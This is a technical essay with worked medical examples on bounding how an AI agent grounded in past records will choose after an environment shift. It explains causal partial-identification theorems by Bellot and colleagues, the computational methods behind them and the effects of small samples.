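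Under do(z), this extra step is unnecessary. Among the patients whom the shift changes, the model that attains the bound assigns a utility of 1 to d* and 0 to every other decision, so it is the worst case for all the alternatives to d* at once. If an alternative still beats d* in this model, it beats d* in every valid model. Otherwise, d* is optimal in this model, possibly in a tie, and the observer can't rule d* out.

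The coin example differs from the clinic example because one unknown number determines the value of all the bets, and whatever makes the bet on tails worse makes the mixed bet better. In the clinic, the missing results for each treatment are separate unknowns, so all the rival treatments can fail in the same valid model.

The hospital can therefore compute L and U for each treatment, find the largest L, and rule out every treatment whose U is below it. When the bounds are tight, each remaining treatment is optimal in at least one valid model, so the remaining treatments are exactly those the program might choose.

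### How large a difference the records must show

The condition is easier to read when the decisions influence neither the context nor the natural value of Z. Then P_d(z) and P_d(c, z) are the same for every decision, and we can drop the subscript. Every fraction in L(d) and U(d*) has the same bottom, so it cancels. After dividing by P(c, z), the condition for excluding d* becomes

E_d[Y | c, z] − E_d*[Y | c, z] > (1 − P(z)) / P(c, z)

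The left side is the recorded difference between the two decisions among cases with context c and Z = z. The right side is the number of cases that the shift would change, relative to the number of recorded cases relevant to the comparison.

Without a context, the right-hand side is (1 − P(z)) / P(z):

| P(z) | Difference needed to exclude a decision |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | more than 1.5 |
| 0.5 | more than 1 |
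| 0.67 | more than 0.5 |
| 0.8 | more than 0.25 |
| 0.9 | more than 0.11 |

Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the difference can't be more than 1. The observer can therefore exclude a decision only if P(z) is above one half. In the first medical case P(z) is 0.4, so neither treatment could have been excluded, even if d1 had always worked among patients with healthy blood pressure and d0 never had. In the second medical case the difference of 0.5 is twice what is needed to exclude d0. With the same success rates, the hospital could exclude d0 whenever more than two thirds of the old patients had healthy blood pressure.

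If the treatments do influence blood pressure, each has its own P_d(z). Without a context, L(d) is at most P_d(z) and U(d*) is at least 1 − P_d*(z), so the hospital can exclude anything only if P_d(z) + P_d*(z) > 1.

A context makes the condition harder to meet, because P(c, z) is usually smaller than P(z). Suppose again that 80% of the old patients had healthy blood pressure, 70% without headaches and 10% with headaches. In both groups, d1 always works and d0 works half the time.

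| Context | P(c, z) | Recorded difference | Difference needed | Can the hospital exclude d0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No headaches | 0.7 | 0.5 | more than 0.29 | Yes |
| Headaches | 0.1 | 0.5 | more than 2 | No |

For patients with headaches, the obstacle is that the second drug might cause headaches in all of the 20% whose blood pressure it changes. Two thirds of the patients with headaches in the new clinic would then be people about whom there is no information in the records. If the context were being over 70 instead, the drug couldn't change who is in it. Suppose 12% of patients are over 70, and 10% are over 70 with healthy blood pressure. Only the remaining 2% are unknown, so a difference of more than 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 is enough.

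The effect is severe for agents that see a lot of detail. If k contexts are equally common at every blood pressure, P(c, z) is P(z)/k, and the observer can exclude a decision only if P(z) is above k/(k + 1). With 10 contexts, this means that more than about 91% of cases must already have had Z = z, and with 1,000 contexts, more than about 99.9%. A program that reads a patient's whole medical file may never see the same context twice, so the observer will be able to exclude very little with Theorem 1 without also knowing that the shift leaves most of the context unchanged.

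The program might also see the blood pressure reading. The context is then Z, and P(c, z) equals P(z), so the thresholds are the same as for a program that sees nothing. In the first medical case, the hospital may have watched the program prefer d1 for hundreds of healthy readings, but it still can't predict the program's choice in the new clinic, where every patient has that same reading. The program takes into account that a drug produced the reading, and that healthy blood pressure no longer identifies the patients for whom d1 worked so well.

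### Earlier choices always remain possible

In one valid model, blood pressure influences neither headaches nor recovery, but is more often healthy in patients who would have recovered anyway. The second drug makes no difference in this model, so each treatment has the same expected utility in each context as it had in the old clinic, and the program makes the same choices. Since the model fits any record from the old clinic alone, no such record can rule out the treatment that the program preferred there.

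Theorem 1 can therefore exclude only decisions that were already inferior in the same context, so it can never show that a preference will reverse. In the second medical case, for example, d1 must have worked for at least 80% of all patients in the old clinic and d0 for at most 60%, and the theorem shows that the preference for d1 will persist after the shift.

How much this matters depends on what the hospital is worried about. If the program has learned to avoid a dangerous treatment, Theorem 1 can show that it won't start using that treatment when conditions change. But if the treatment the program now prefers becomes dangerous alongside the second drug, the hospital would want to know that the program will stop using it, and no number of records from the old clinic can establish that.

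### When only one decision remains

For strong predictability, one decision has to beat all the others in every valid model. This means that there is a decision d for which

L(d) − U(d*) > 0 for every other decision d*

When the decisions influence neither C nor Z, the recorded lead of d over every other decision must exceed (1 − P(z)) / P(c, z).

Bellot and colleagues describe this condition in a brief remark, where they suggest replacing "for some d ≠ d*" in Theorem 1 with "for all d ≠ d*". But d* is the decision that loses in the theorem, so if nothing else changes, the new condition describes a decision that loses to every other decision, not one that wins against every other. The difference matters only when there are three or more decisions, because with two, if one loses the other wins.

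Two invented histories with three treatments show this. In both, 80% of patients had healthy blood pressure and the program receives no context. The table gives each treatment's success rate among patients with healthy blood pressure, followed by its range of expected utility in the new clinic.

| Treatment | First history: success rate | First history: range | Second history: success rate | Second history: range |
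|---|---|---|---|---|
| d0 | 0.2 | 0.16 to 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| d1 | 0.6 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.6 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| d2 | 0.7 | 0.56 to 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.80 to 1.00 |

In the first history, d0 loses to both d1 and d2 in every valid model. This meets the remark's condition as written, but the program might still choose either d1 or d2, so it is only weakly predictable. In the second history, d2 beats both d0 and d1 in every valid model, so the program is strongly predictable. The remark's condition as written is not met here, because the ranges for d0 and d1 overlap and neither loses to all its rivals. To match the definition, the condition should fix the winner d first and then require it to beat every d*.

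Records from one environment can never rule out the decision that the agent preferred there, so whenever they make the agent strongly predictable under do(z), the prediction is that it will make the same choice as before.

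## Bounds when the change is unknown or partly known

In the second medical case, the hospital could predict the program's choice because it knew exactly what the second drug would do. People often know much less about a new environment. If the program moves to another city, with different diets and doctors, the hospital might be able to tell it only that patients' blood pressure will be determined in some new way. Bellot and colleagues prove two results for such changes. Theorem 3 covers an agent told only which variables are affected, and Theorem 4 covers one also told how common each context will be.

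### When the agent knows only that something has changed

Under Theorem 3, the observer can't rule out any decision in any context. Whatever the history contains, the preference gap between two decisions can be anything from −1 to 1.

The hospital still doesn't know which world model the program has, and now it also doesn't know how the program will fill in the missing details of the change. A program that is told only that blood pressure will be different has to form its own expectation of who will have healthy blood pressure and why. A vague warning therefore makes the program harder to predict than no warning. If it had no warning, the program would keep choosing as it did in the old clinic, and the hospital could work out those choices from the records.

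Bellot and colleagues prove the theorem for the case where Z and Y each have two values. For a given treatment, every patient then belongs to one of four response types:

| Response type | Outcome with unhealthy blood pressure (Z = 0) | Outcome with healthy blood pressure (Z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Never well | Bad | Bad |
| Well only if healthy | Bad | Good |
| Well only if unhealthy | Good | Bad |
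| Always well | Good | Good |

The records show each patient at only one blood pressure, so we can't determine a patient's type from them. Someone who had healthy blood pressure and did well could be "well only if healthy" or "always well". The other three combinations of blood pressure and outcome also fit two types each.

The hospital's records are therefore consistent with nobody being "always well", in which case every recorded success depended on the patient's blood pressure. Suppose also that in the new clinic, the patients who do well only with healthy blood pressure all have unhealthy blood pressure, and those who do well only with unhealthy blood pressure all have healthy blood pressure. The treatment then fails for everyone, and its expected utility is 0. The expected utility is 1 if instead nobody is "never well" and every patient in the new clinic has a blood pressure with which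 they do well.

This argument deals with one treatment at a time, but a preference gap compares two treatments under the same change. A single model can still make one treatment fail and another succeed. Suppose every patient's blood pressure in the new clinic is the opposite of what it would have been in the old one, and that at this opposite value d* works for everyone and every other treatment fails. The old records contain no patient at the opposite value, so they are consistent with this model, and the gap for d over d* is −1. Any treatment can be d*, so each one is optimal in some valid model. For gaps between −1 and 1, let d work for a share s of the patients and d* for the rest, which gives a gap of 2s − 1.

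The recorded results of patients who already had Z = z still apply in the new environment if the intervention is known. If the change is unknown, the program may predict that every patient's blood pressure will differ from what was recorded, in which case none of the results apply.

### If chance alone decides the new value

The proof requires the new blood pressure to match the patients' response types. This is possible only if the new function for Z uses some of the same hidden causes as the outcome. Bellot and colleagues allow this because they count any new function that leaves a valid model as a shift. Some dependence of this kind is realistic. For example, doctors in the new clinic might give blood pressure drugs to patients who look frail, and frailty might also affect how well d1 works. A perfect match is far-fetched, but the hospital can't rule it out without knowing what the program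 expects.

Suppose, however, that the program knows that a lottery will decide each patient's blood pressure, without knowing the odds. Bellot and colleagues don't consider this case, but the bound follows from Theorem 1. Assume that the program sees nothing about the patient, and let q(z) be the probability that the lottery gives the value z. The lottery ignores the hidden causes, so the patients who get z are typical of all patients. The gap is then a weighted average of the gaps under known interventions:

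Δ(lottery) = Σ q(z) · Δ(do(z)), summed over the values z

An average can't be lower than its smallest term, and it equals that term if the program believes the lottery always gives the corresponding value. The lower bound is therefore the smallest of the lower bounds for known interventions.

To apply this to the medical cases, we need the results for patients with unhealthy blood pressure. Each treatment works a third of the time in these patients. The table gives the smallest gap for d1 over d0.

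| | Everyone has Z = 1 | Everyone has Z = 0 | Lottery with unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First medical case | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Second medical case | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Both bounds in the last column are above −1, so the history now gives the hospital some information. But neither this history nor any other could exclude a treatment. Theorem 1 can exclude a decision only if P_d(z) + P_d*(z) is above 1, and at most one value of Z can meet this condition, because these sums total 2 across all values of Z. For any other value the bound is zero or less, and the program may believe that the lottery favours that value. In the best possible history, half the patients had healthy blood pressure, d1 always worked and d0 never did. The bound is then exactly 0, so d0 might tie with d1 but could never beat it.

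The result changes if the program sees the blood pressure reading before it decides. Patients with a healthy reading are then a random sample of all patients, just as if the second drug had given everyone healthy blood pressure. In the second medical case, the gap for these patients is at least 0.2 whatever the odds of the lottery, so the hospital can exclude d0 for them. Theorem 3's conclusion therefore depends, when the agent can see Z, on letting the new Z share hidden causes with the outcome. If the agent can't see Z, a lottery narrows the range of the gap but still doesn't let the observer exclude anything.

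Knowing the lottery's odds also helps. If the program has no blood pressure reading but has the odds, which give 90% of patients healthy blood pressure, the smallest gap in the second medical case is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.1, which excludes d0.

### When the agent knows how common each context will be

Theorem 4 uses similar frequency information but doesn't assume a lottery. The agent has to see the changed variables Z as part of its context and know how often each context will occur in the new environment. Bellot and colleagues point out that demographic data exist for most regions, while the effects of treatments there are often unknown. The hospital could give the program these demographic data before the move.

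Suppose 90% of patients in the new clinic have healthy blood pressure, for reasons nobody has explained, and the program receives each patient's reading. Bellot and colleagues describe this example as a move from younger to older patients, with Z = 1 standing for high blood pressure, but the arithmetic is the same. The theorem applies only if the two groups differ only in how their blood pressure comes about and in whatever follows from it. That is doubtful for younger and older patients, who may respond differently to a treatment even at the same blood pressure.

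The derivation starts from what would happen if everyone had healthy blood pressure. This is the same for both clinics, because a patient's outcome at a given blood pressure doesn't depend on what caused it. In the second medical case, if everyone had healthy blood pressure, d1 would work for 800 to 1,000 of 1,000 typical patients and d0 for 400 to 600.

But only 900 of the 1,000 patients in the new clinic have healthy blood pressure, and the other 100 could be any of the patients. In the worst case for d1, it would have worked for all 100, which leaves 700 successes among the 900. In the best case for d0, it would have failed for all 100, which leaves all 600 possible successes among the 900. The success rate of d1 among patients with healthy readings is therefore higher than that of d0 by at least (700 − 600)/900, or about 0.11, so the hospital can still exclude d0 for these patients.

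In the first medical case, if everyone had healthy blood pressure, d1 would work for 400 to 1,000 patients and d0 for 200 to 800. The same steps give (300 − 800)/900, which Bellot and colleagues report as −0.55. They report −1 for d0 over d1, so neither treatment can be excluded.

For a general context c, let z be the value of Z in that context and let P_σ(c) be the share of cases with context c in the new environment. The agent sees the context before it decides, so the shares of cases don't depend on the decision. The successes of d* in context c, as a share of all cases, come to at most

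E_d*[Y | c] · P(c) + 1 − P(z)

This adds to the recorded successes everyone who had a different value of Z in the old environment. For d, start with everyone in the context and subtract the largest possible number of failures:

P_σ(c) − (1 − E_d[Y | c]) · P(c) − (1 − P(z))

Subtracting the first expression from the second and dividing by P_σ(c) gives the bound in Theorem 4:

Δ(d over d*) ≥ 1 − (2 + E_d*[Y | c] · P(c) − E_d[Y | c] · P(c) − 2P(z) + P(c)) / P_σ(c)

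If the right side is positive for some d, the agent will not choose d* in context c.

This formula comes from the preprint's appendix. The preprint's main text has the opposite sign on the last two terms, 2P(z) and P(c), which would give −1.44 for d1 over d0 in the first medical case. That value is lower than any preference gap can be and contradicts the paper's figure of −0.55. The conference version by Bellot and colleagues puts all the terms over one denominator, as the appendix does.

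The next table shows how the bound for d1 over d0 among patients with healthy readings changes with the share of these patients in the new clinic.

| Share with healthy blood pressure in the new clinic | First medical case | Second medical case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −1.00 | −0.14 |
| 0.8 | −0.75 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | −0.56 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | −0.40 | 0.20 |

In the last row, everyone has healthy blood pressure, and the figures are the same as those for the second drug. In the row for 0.8, the hospital can no longer exclude d0, even though 80% of the old patients in the second medical case also had healthy blood pressure. This is because the 80% may not be all the same people. If 200 patients have lost their healthy blood pressure and the 200 who lacked it have gained it, d1 and d0 could each work for 600 of the 800 patients with healthy readings.

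The theorem also doesn't rule out either treatment for patients with unhealthy readings, because the formula gives a number far below −1 for them. These patients make up 10% of those at the new clinic.

### Why the bound is not tight

A result of zero or less in Theorem 4 doesn't prove that the agent might choose d*. Bellot and colleagues say the bound isn't tight in general, and the medical examples show two reasons why.

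The formula can allow impossible outcomes. For d0 over d1 in the first medical case, it allows d1 up to 1,000 successes among the 900 patients with healthy readings. If we cap the successes at 900, the smallest gap becomes (100 − 900)/900, or about −0.89, instead of −1. This gap occurs in a valid model where d1 works for everyone with healthy blood pressure and d0 would have worked for the 100 patients without it.

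A cap shortens the interval, but when the context consists only of Z, it never makes a zero or negative bound positive. A more serious loss can occur when the context includes more than Z, because the formula uses the new frequency of only one context.

Suppose the program receives both blood pressure and headaches as inputs. As in the earlier example, 700 of 1,000 old patients had healthy blood pressure and no headaches, 100 had healthy blood pressure and headaches, and 200 had unhealthy blood pressure. Among those with healthy blood pressure, d1 always works and d0 works half the time. In the new clinic, all 1,000 patients have healthy blood pressure. Of these, 750 have no headaches and 250 do, and the program has these two counts.

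For the 750 patients without headaches, Theorem 4 gives a bound of 0, which doesn't exclude d0, because the formula allows all 200 patients whose blood pressure has changed to be in this group. But the other 800 patients have the same blood pressure as before and therefore the same symptoms, so 700 of them are in the group. Only 50 of the 200 can be in it, and the other 150 must have headaches. So d1 works for at least 700 of the 750, and d0 for at most 350 + 50 = 400. The gap between their success rates is at least 300/750 = 0.4, so the program will not choose d0.

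Theorem 1 gives a bound of about 0.17 for the same patients without using the frequency of headaches in the new clinic. An observer who relied only on Theorem 4 would miss this prediction, even though it requires less information.

Like Theorem 1, Theorem 4 can exclude little when the agent sees a lot of detail. The observer can exclude d* only if

P_σ(c) > 2(1 − P(z)) + P(c) · (1 − E_d[Y | c] + E_d*[Y | c])

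If 80% of the old patients had healthy blood pressure, the first term on the right is 0.4. Even if d had a perfect record and d* had none, the context would have to cover more than 40% of the new patients.

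## How more data, missing data and causal knowledge alter the bounds

So far, the hospital has had one decision history that covers every treatment, and it has assumed nothing about which variables affect which. A real hospital may have records from several clinics, no records of a treatment the program avoids, or some medical knowledge about causes. Each of these changes which world models are valid, and therefore the bounds.

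### Records from several environments

Suppose the new clinic will give every patient two extra drugs, one that sets blood pressure to the healthy level (Z1 = 1) and one that does the same for blood sugar (Z2 = 1). In the old clinic, 60% of patients had healthy blood pressure and 60% had healthy blood sugar. The two were independent, so only 36% had both. Without a context, the recorded difference between two treatments would have to exceed (1 − 0.36)/0.36, or about 1.78, to exclude the worse one. The difference cannot be more than 1, so the old records cannot exclude any treatment.

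Now suppose the program has also worked in a "pressure clinic", where every patient took the blood pressure drug but not the other drug. There, 60% of patients had healthy levels of both, so the required difference falls to (1 − 0.6)/0.6, or about 0.67. If d1 worked for all of these patients and d0 for fewer than a third of them, the hospital can exclude d0.

Bellot and colleagues extend Theorem 1 to k histories in this way (Theorem 2). A history qualifies if the variables set in it are among those the new environment will set, and have the same values. Let L_i(d) and U_i(d) be the bounds that history i gives for the expected utility of d in the new environment. The theorem states that an agent grounded in all k environments is weakly predictable if and only if there is a decision d* for which

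max_i L_i(d) − min_j U_j(d*) > 0 for some other decision d

The two bounds can come from different histories because the agent has a single world model that must fit all of them. The program must therefore have learned in each clinic. If other doctors ran the pressure clinic, its records show what is true there but not what the program believes, unless someone trained the program on them.

A history in which some variables are already set is at least as informative as the original (Corollary 3). Of 1,000 typical patients in the pressure clinic, 600 have healthy levels of both. They include the 360 who would have had healthy levels of both in the old clinic, because the drug changes nothing for them.

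Which variable is already set also matters. If 90% of the old patients had healthy blood pressure but only 40% had healthy blood sugar, records from a clinic with the sugar drug would lower the required difference to 0.11. Records from a clinic with the pressure drug would leave it at 1.5, which is impossible to reach. In general, choosing among experiments is much harder. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) studies how to choose experiments that narrow the interval. It notes that finding the cheapest set of experiments that identifies an effect exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large problem.

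### Predicting a reversal

Records from one environment can never exclude the decision the agent preferred there, but records from two environments can exclude a decision the agent preferred in both. The next table shows an invented example, with 1,000 typical patients in each clinic. The sugar clinic gives everyone the blood sugar drug but not the blood pressure drug.

| | Pressure clinic | Sugar clinic |
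|---|---|---|
| Patients with healthy levels of both | 800 | 500 |
| d1 works for | all 800 of them and nobody else | all 500 of them and nobody else |
| d0 works for | 700 of them and all 200 others | 200 of them and all 500 others |
| Total successes, d1 | 800 | 500 |
| Total successes, d0 | 900 | 700 |

The program prefers d0 in both clinics. In the new clinic, where everyone takes both drugs, the pressure clinic's records show that d1 would have at least 800 successes. The sugar clinic's records show that d0 would have at least 300 failures, so at most 700 successes. The preference gap for d1 over d0 is therefore at least 0.1, and the hospital can predict that the program will switch to d1.

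### Where Theorem 2 is not tight

Bellot and colleagues state the theorem for any number of environments but prove tightness only for two. Even with two, they match their model only to the record of one decision in one environment and the record of the other decision in the other. With three environments, the "only if" half of the theorem can fail.

For example, suppose each healthy level again has a probability of 0.6, and the hospital has records from the old clinic, the pressure clinic and the sugar clinic. In all three, d1 always works for patients with healthy levels of both, and d0 works for half of them. The best lower bound for d1 is 0.6 and the best upper bound for d0 is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The theorem's bound on the gap is therefore 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the theorem does not rule out the program choosing d0.

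But the hospital can combine the records instead of picking the best one. The pressure clinic's records show what both drugs would do for 600 of 1,000 typical patients, and the sugar clinic's records show it for another 600. The patients in both groups are those who have healthy blood pressure and blood sugar without any drug, and the old clinic's records show that there are 360 of them. (The overlap is the same in world models where blood pressure affects blood sugar or the reverse, because the influence can't run both ways.) So d1 works for at least 600 + 600 − 360 = 840 patients. Similarly, d0 fails for at least 300 + 300 − 180 = 420, so it works for at most 580. The gap between their success rates is at least 0.26, so the program will choose d1.

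### When the agent never takes a decision

A competent agent stops taking decisions that turn out badly, so its later records may not contain those decisions. If they are missing, Lemma 1 can't recover their effects.

Suppose that in the second medical case the program only ever gave d1. This treatment worked for all 800 of the 1,000 patients with healthy blood pressure and for a third of the other 200, so its success rate in the old clinic was about 0.87. The hospital has no results for d0. It knows only that the program prefers d1, and therefore that the program expects d0 to succeed at most 87% of the time in the old clinic. The smallest preference gap for d1 over d0 in the new clinic now follows in three steps:

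1. The records of d1 are complete, so its lowest expected utility is still 0.8.
2. In one valid model, d0 works in the old clinic for the 800 patients with healthy blood pressure and for nobody else. Its success rate there is 0.8, which is below 0.87 and so agrees with the program's preference. Once the second drug has corrected everyone's blood pressure, d0 works for the other 200 as well, and its expected utility is 1.
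3. The smallest gap is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2.

With records of d0, the smallest gap was 0.2. Those records included 400 failures among patients with healthy blood pressure, so the expected utility of d0 could be at most 0.6. Without the records, the hospital can't exclude d0.

The preference for d1 sometimes tightens the bound. If d1 had worked for only 400 of the 800 patients with healthy blood pressure and for nobody else, d0 could have worked for at most 400 patients in the old clinic, and so for at most 600 in the new one. The smallest possible gap would be −0.2, compared with −0.6 if the hospital ignored the preference.

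But the preference alone can never exclude a decision. Suppose the treatments don't influence Z, and let e be the overall success rate of the preferred treatment in the old clinic. Among the patients whom the shift leaves unchanged, the successes of either treatment can be at most the smaller of P(z) and e. The missing treatment could reach this limit and also work for everyone whom the shift changes, a share of 1 − P(z). The lower bound on the gap is therefore at most −(1 − P(z)).

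This makes it hard to know whether a program will keep avoiding a dangerous treatment. A program that has never used the treatment looks safest, but its record provides the least evidence about what it would do if its environment changed.

The hospital can get the missing data on d0 in two ways. It can keep the records from the program's training, when the program was still trying different treatments, or it can give d0 to some patients in the old clinic. Under the grounding assumption, the program's beliefs about every treatment are correct in the old clinic, so the true results of d0 there are also the results the program expects. This assumption is harder to believe for a treatment the program has never tried.

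Missing data in one context need not affect predictions in another. If the decisions influence neither Z nor the context, the bounds for patients with headaches depend only on the results of each treatment in those patients, so they are the same whether or not the program ever gave d0 to anyone else.

### Knowing that a variable removes confounding

The bounds are wide because patients whose blood pressure is healthy anyway may differ from those who need a drug. Suppose the hospital also records whether each patient exercises, W = 1 or W = 0, and exercise accounts for all the relevant differences. Among patients with the same exercise habits, those with naturally healthy blood pressure then respond to treatment just as the others would if a drug corrected their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues write this assumption (Example 6) as

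P_{d,z}(y | w) = P_d(y | w, z)

The left side is the probability of outcome y in group w when the drug sets Z to z, and the right side is the recorded probability among patients in group w who had Z = z anyway. The expected utility of d after the shift is then an average of recorded results:

Ê[Y | do(z, d)] = Σ E_d[Y | w, z] · P̂_{d,z}(w), summed over the values w

The only unknown is P̂_{d,z}(w), the share of patients in group w after the shift, because blood pressure might itself affect whether people exercise. By the same argument as for contexts, this share lies between P_d(w, z) and P_d(w, z) + 1 − P_d(z). Let m(d) and M(d) be the lowest and highest success rates of d in any exercise group, among patients with Z = z. Putting in the two extremes gives

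E_d[Y | z] · P_d(z) + m(d) · (1 − P_d(z)) ≤ Ê[Y | do(z, d)] ≤ E_d[Y | z] · P_d(z) + M(d) · (1 − P_d(z))

Without the assumption, m(d) would be 0 and M(d) would be 1. With the assumption, the patients whom the shift changes are still unobserved, but they have to resemble some group in the records.

Apply this to the first medical case, where 400 of 1,000 patients had healthy blood pressure and Theorem 1 excluded nothing. Suppose the exercise records for those 400 are as follows:

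| Group | Patients with healthy blood pressure | Success rate of d1 | Success rate of d0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 300 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Doesn't exercise | 100 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Overall, d1 always works and d0 works half the time, as before. Since d1 works in both groups, its expected utility in the new clinic is exactly 1. The expected utility of d0 is at least 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.32 and at most 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56. The smallest possible gap between d1 and d0 rises from −0.4 to 0.44, so the hospital can predict that the program will choose d1.

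If blood pressure doesn't affect exercise, the share of patients who exercise stays the same as in the old clinic, so the gap can be calculated exactly. Half of all patients there exercised, so the expected utility of d0 is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the gap is 0.6.

Bellot and colleagues bound each treatment separately, which loses information when the treatments don't influence exercise, because the mix of patients in the new clinic is then the same for both treatments. Suppose the success rates in the two groups are 0.9 and 0.5 for d1, and 0.8 and 0.4 for d0. The separate intervals may overlap, but d1 is better by 0.1 in each group and therefore in any mix. An observer can exclude a treatment that does worse than another in every group, however rare Z = z was in the history.

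All of this depends on the program's world model including the assumption, even if the assumption is a medical fact. Bellot and colleagues suggest giving the program this information so that it can update its world model. The hospital would then need some reason to think that the program has done so.

### Computing bounds without a formula

The three-clinic example shows that a formula can leave out information, and working out a new one for every combination of records and assumptions is slow. A computer can instead search the valid models directly. This is possible even though the hidden causes could take infinitely many values, because only their effects on the observed variables matter.

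If the treatments in the first medical case don't influence blood pressure, each patient has one of 2 natural blood pressure levels. There are 4 combinations of blood pressure and treatment, each with a good or bad outcome, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of response. This makes 2 × 16 = 32 types of patient, and any world model amounts to a list of 32 probabilities. The records fix the values of certain weighted sums of these probabilities, and the preference gap is another weighted sum of them. Finding the gap's smallest possible value is therefore a linear programme, which standard methods solve quickly. The answer is −0.4, as in Theorem 1.

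The observer can add information as extra conditions. A program's preference for d1 over a treatment it never took adds one linear inequality. Records from the pressure and sugar clinics add equations about the same patient types, and the computer then finds the gap of 0.26 that Theorem 2 misses.

Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, proved that a finite list of types is enough for any causal diagram whose observed variables have finitely many values. A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. They call the resulting models canonical. If the diagram has several independent hidden causes, their probabilities multiply, and the problem becomes a polynomial programme, which is harder to solve. Solving it exactly still gives a tight bound, but the computing time grows exponentially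 in the worst case.

The number of types also grows quickly. If a binary outcome depends on k binary variables, there are 2^(2^k) response patterns, which is 16 for two variables and about 4.3 billion for five.

Zhang and colleagues therefore use random sampling. Their algorithm starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every canonical model before seeing the data, and then draws models in proportion to how probable they are given the data. The range of answers among these models approximates the bound. They tested it on four problems:

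| Problem | True value | Interval found | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated effect that the data identify | 0.51 | Collapses to the true value | The exact answer exists |
| Probability that a treatment is both necessary and sufficient for a good outcome | 0.19 | 0 to 0.68 | Matches the known tight bound |
| Average outcome with aspirin alone after a stroke, on a scale from 0 to 3 | 1.34 | 0.44 to 2.32 | 0.31 to 2.87 from an older method |
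| Counterfactual from mixed observations and experiments, ten values per variable | 0.64 | 0.49 to 0.85 | No earlier method known to them |

The stroke data came from a real randomised trial. Zhang and colleagues filtered it to imitate a study in which hidden factors influenced who got which treatment. Knowing the causal diagram shortened the interval by about a quarter, but the interval still covered more than half of the scale.

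### Environments that differ in unknown ways

Theorem 2 requires environments that differ only by interventions. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) allow any differences, as long as the observer knows which variables may be produced differently in which environments. They build one canonical model for each environment and require the models to share the type probabilities of every variable that is produced in the same way. They then search all the models together for the worst case in the new environment, which gives a tight bound when the probabilities are exact.

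The method can predict how often a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, will be wrong in a new environment. In one simulated example, a classifier has error rates of about 11% and 6% in two known environments. The new environment produces the outcome the way one of them does and the input the way the other does. The classifier's error rate there can be as high as 18%, because a hidden cause of both the input and the outcome may link them differently.

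For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues replace the list of types with neural networks and search by gradually adjusting the networks. In their image test, a classifier has to sort handwritten digits into those below five and those five or above. The digits are red or green, and the colour matches the correct answer 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. In the new environment, the link between colour and answer may be anything.

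| Classifier | Worst error rate in the new environment |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 95% |
| Training for the worst group of examples | about 90% |
| Training for features that predict equally well everywhere | about 65% |
| Guessing at random | 50% |
| Training on grey images | 25% |
| Repeated training against the worst case found so far | about 25% |

The last method is their own. They point out that the comparison is not quite fair, because only their method receives the causal diagram.

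The same mathematics could bound an agent's preference gap, but only if the shared parts are shared in the agent's world model as well as in reality. This is because the agent's decision rule depends on its world model, which the observer doesn't know, whereas with a classifier the observer knows the rule and is uncertain only about the world.

A search for the worst case can also stop too early, which makes the computed bound too narrow. The observer may then exclude a decision that the agent would take. Sampling has the same risk because it can miss rare models near the ends of the interval.

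Some newer methods try to reduce the computation or knowledge required. *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026) replaces the full diagram with an order that limits which variables can affect which, which keeps the problem linear. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) trains a neural network once, on artificial data from canonical models, and then uses it to estimate bounds for new data without solving a new problem each time. This saves time, but an observer who wants to rule out a dangerous decision would have to check that the estimated bounds aren't too narrow.

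### When the records are few

Every bound so far treats the recorded probabilities as exact. Bellot and colleagues state their results for unlimited data and advise caution with small samples. The estimation error is largest for decisions that a competent agent rarely takes.

In the second medical case, the smallest gap of 0.2 for d1 over d0 depends on two recorded probabilities, one for each treatment. Suppose the hospital estimates both from 1,000 records, and the estimates happen to be exactly right. The table gives the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for this bound, using the usual normal approximation.

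| Patients given d0 | Patients given d1 | Lower limit | Can the hospital exclude d0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | −0.06 | No |
| 50 | 950 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 200 | 800 | 0.14 | Yes |

With only 10 patients on d0, the approximation is rough, but it shows that a hospital wanting to predict the program needs a reasonable number of cases in which it took the worse treatment.

A confidence interval for the gap itself has to allow for error at both ends of the range. Econometricians first built intervals that contain the whole range with a fixed probability. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, proposed shorter ones that contain the true value with that probability. If the range is wide, the true value can be close to only one end, so only an error at that end matters. If the range is very narrow, errors at both ends matter and the simplest version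 of their interval becomes unreliable, so they modified it to work at every width. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, showed that their final result relied on an unnoticed assumption about how precisely the data determine an auxiliary quantity, and offered alternatives.

Using several histories creates another problem because Theorem 2 takes the largest of several lower bounds, and the largest estimate is often too high by chance. Suppose the true bound is zero at two clinics, and their independent estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low. The larger estimate will be above zero three times out of four. *Intersection Bounds* (2009) develops corrections for this, including estimates of the lower bound that are no higher than its true value at least half the time.

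### Sharper predictions from a prior

Every valid model counts equally toward a bound, however strange the model is. An observer willing to treat some models as more likely than others can get a probability instead of an interval. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can't weight models by probability, and contrast them with a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues on preventing harm from an agent. Bengio and colleagues assign each theory of how the world works a probability given the data, then use these probabilities to bound the probability of harm. Their theories describe how one state of the world leads to the next. Bellot and colleagues consider their own class of models more general because it also covers shifts in the environment.

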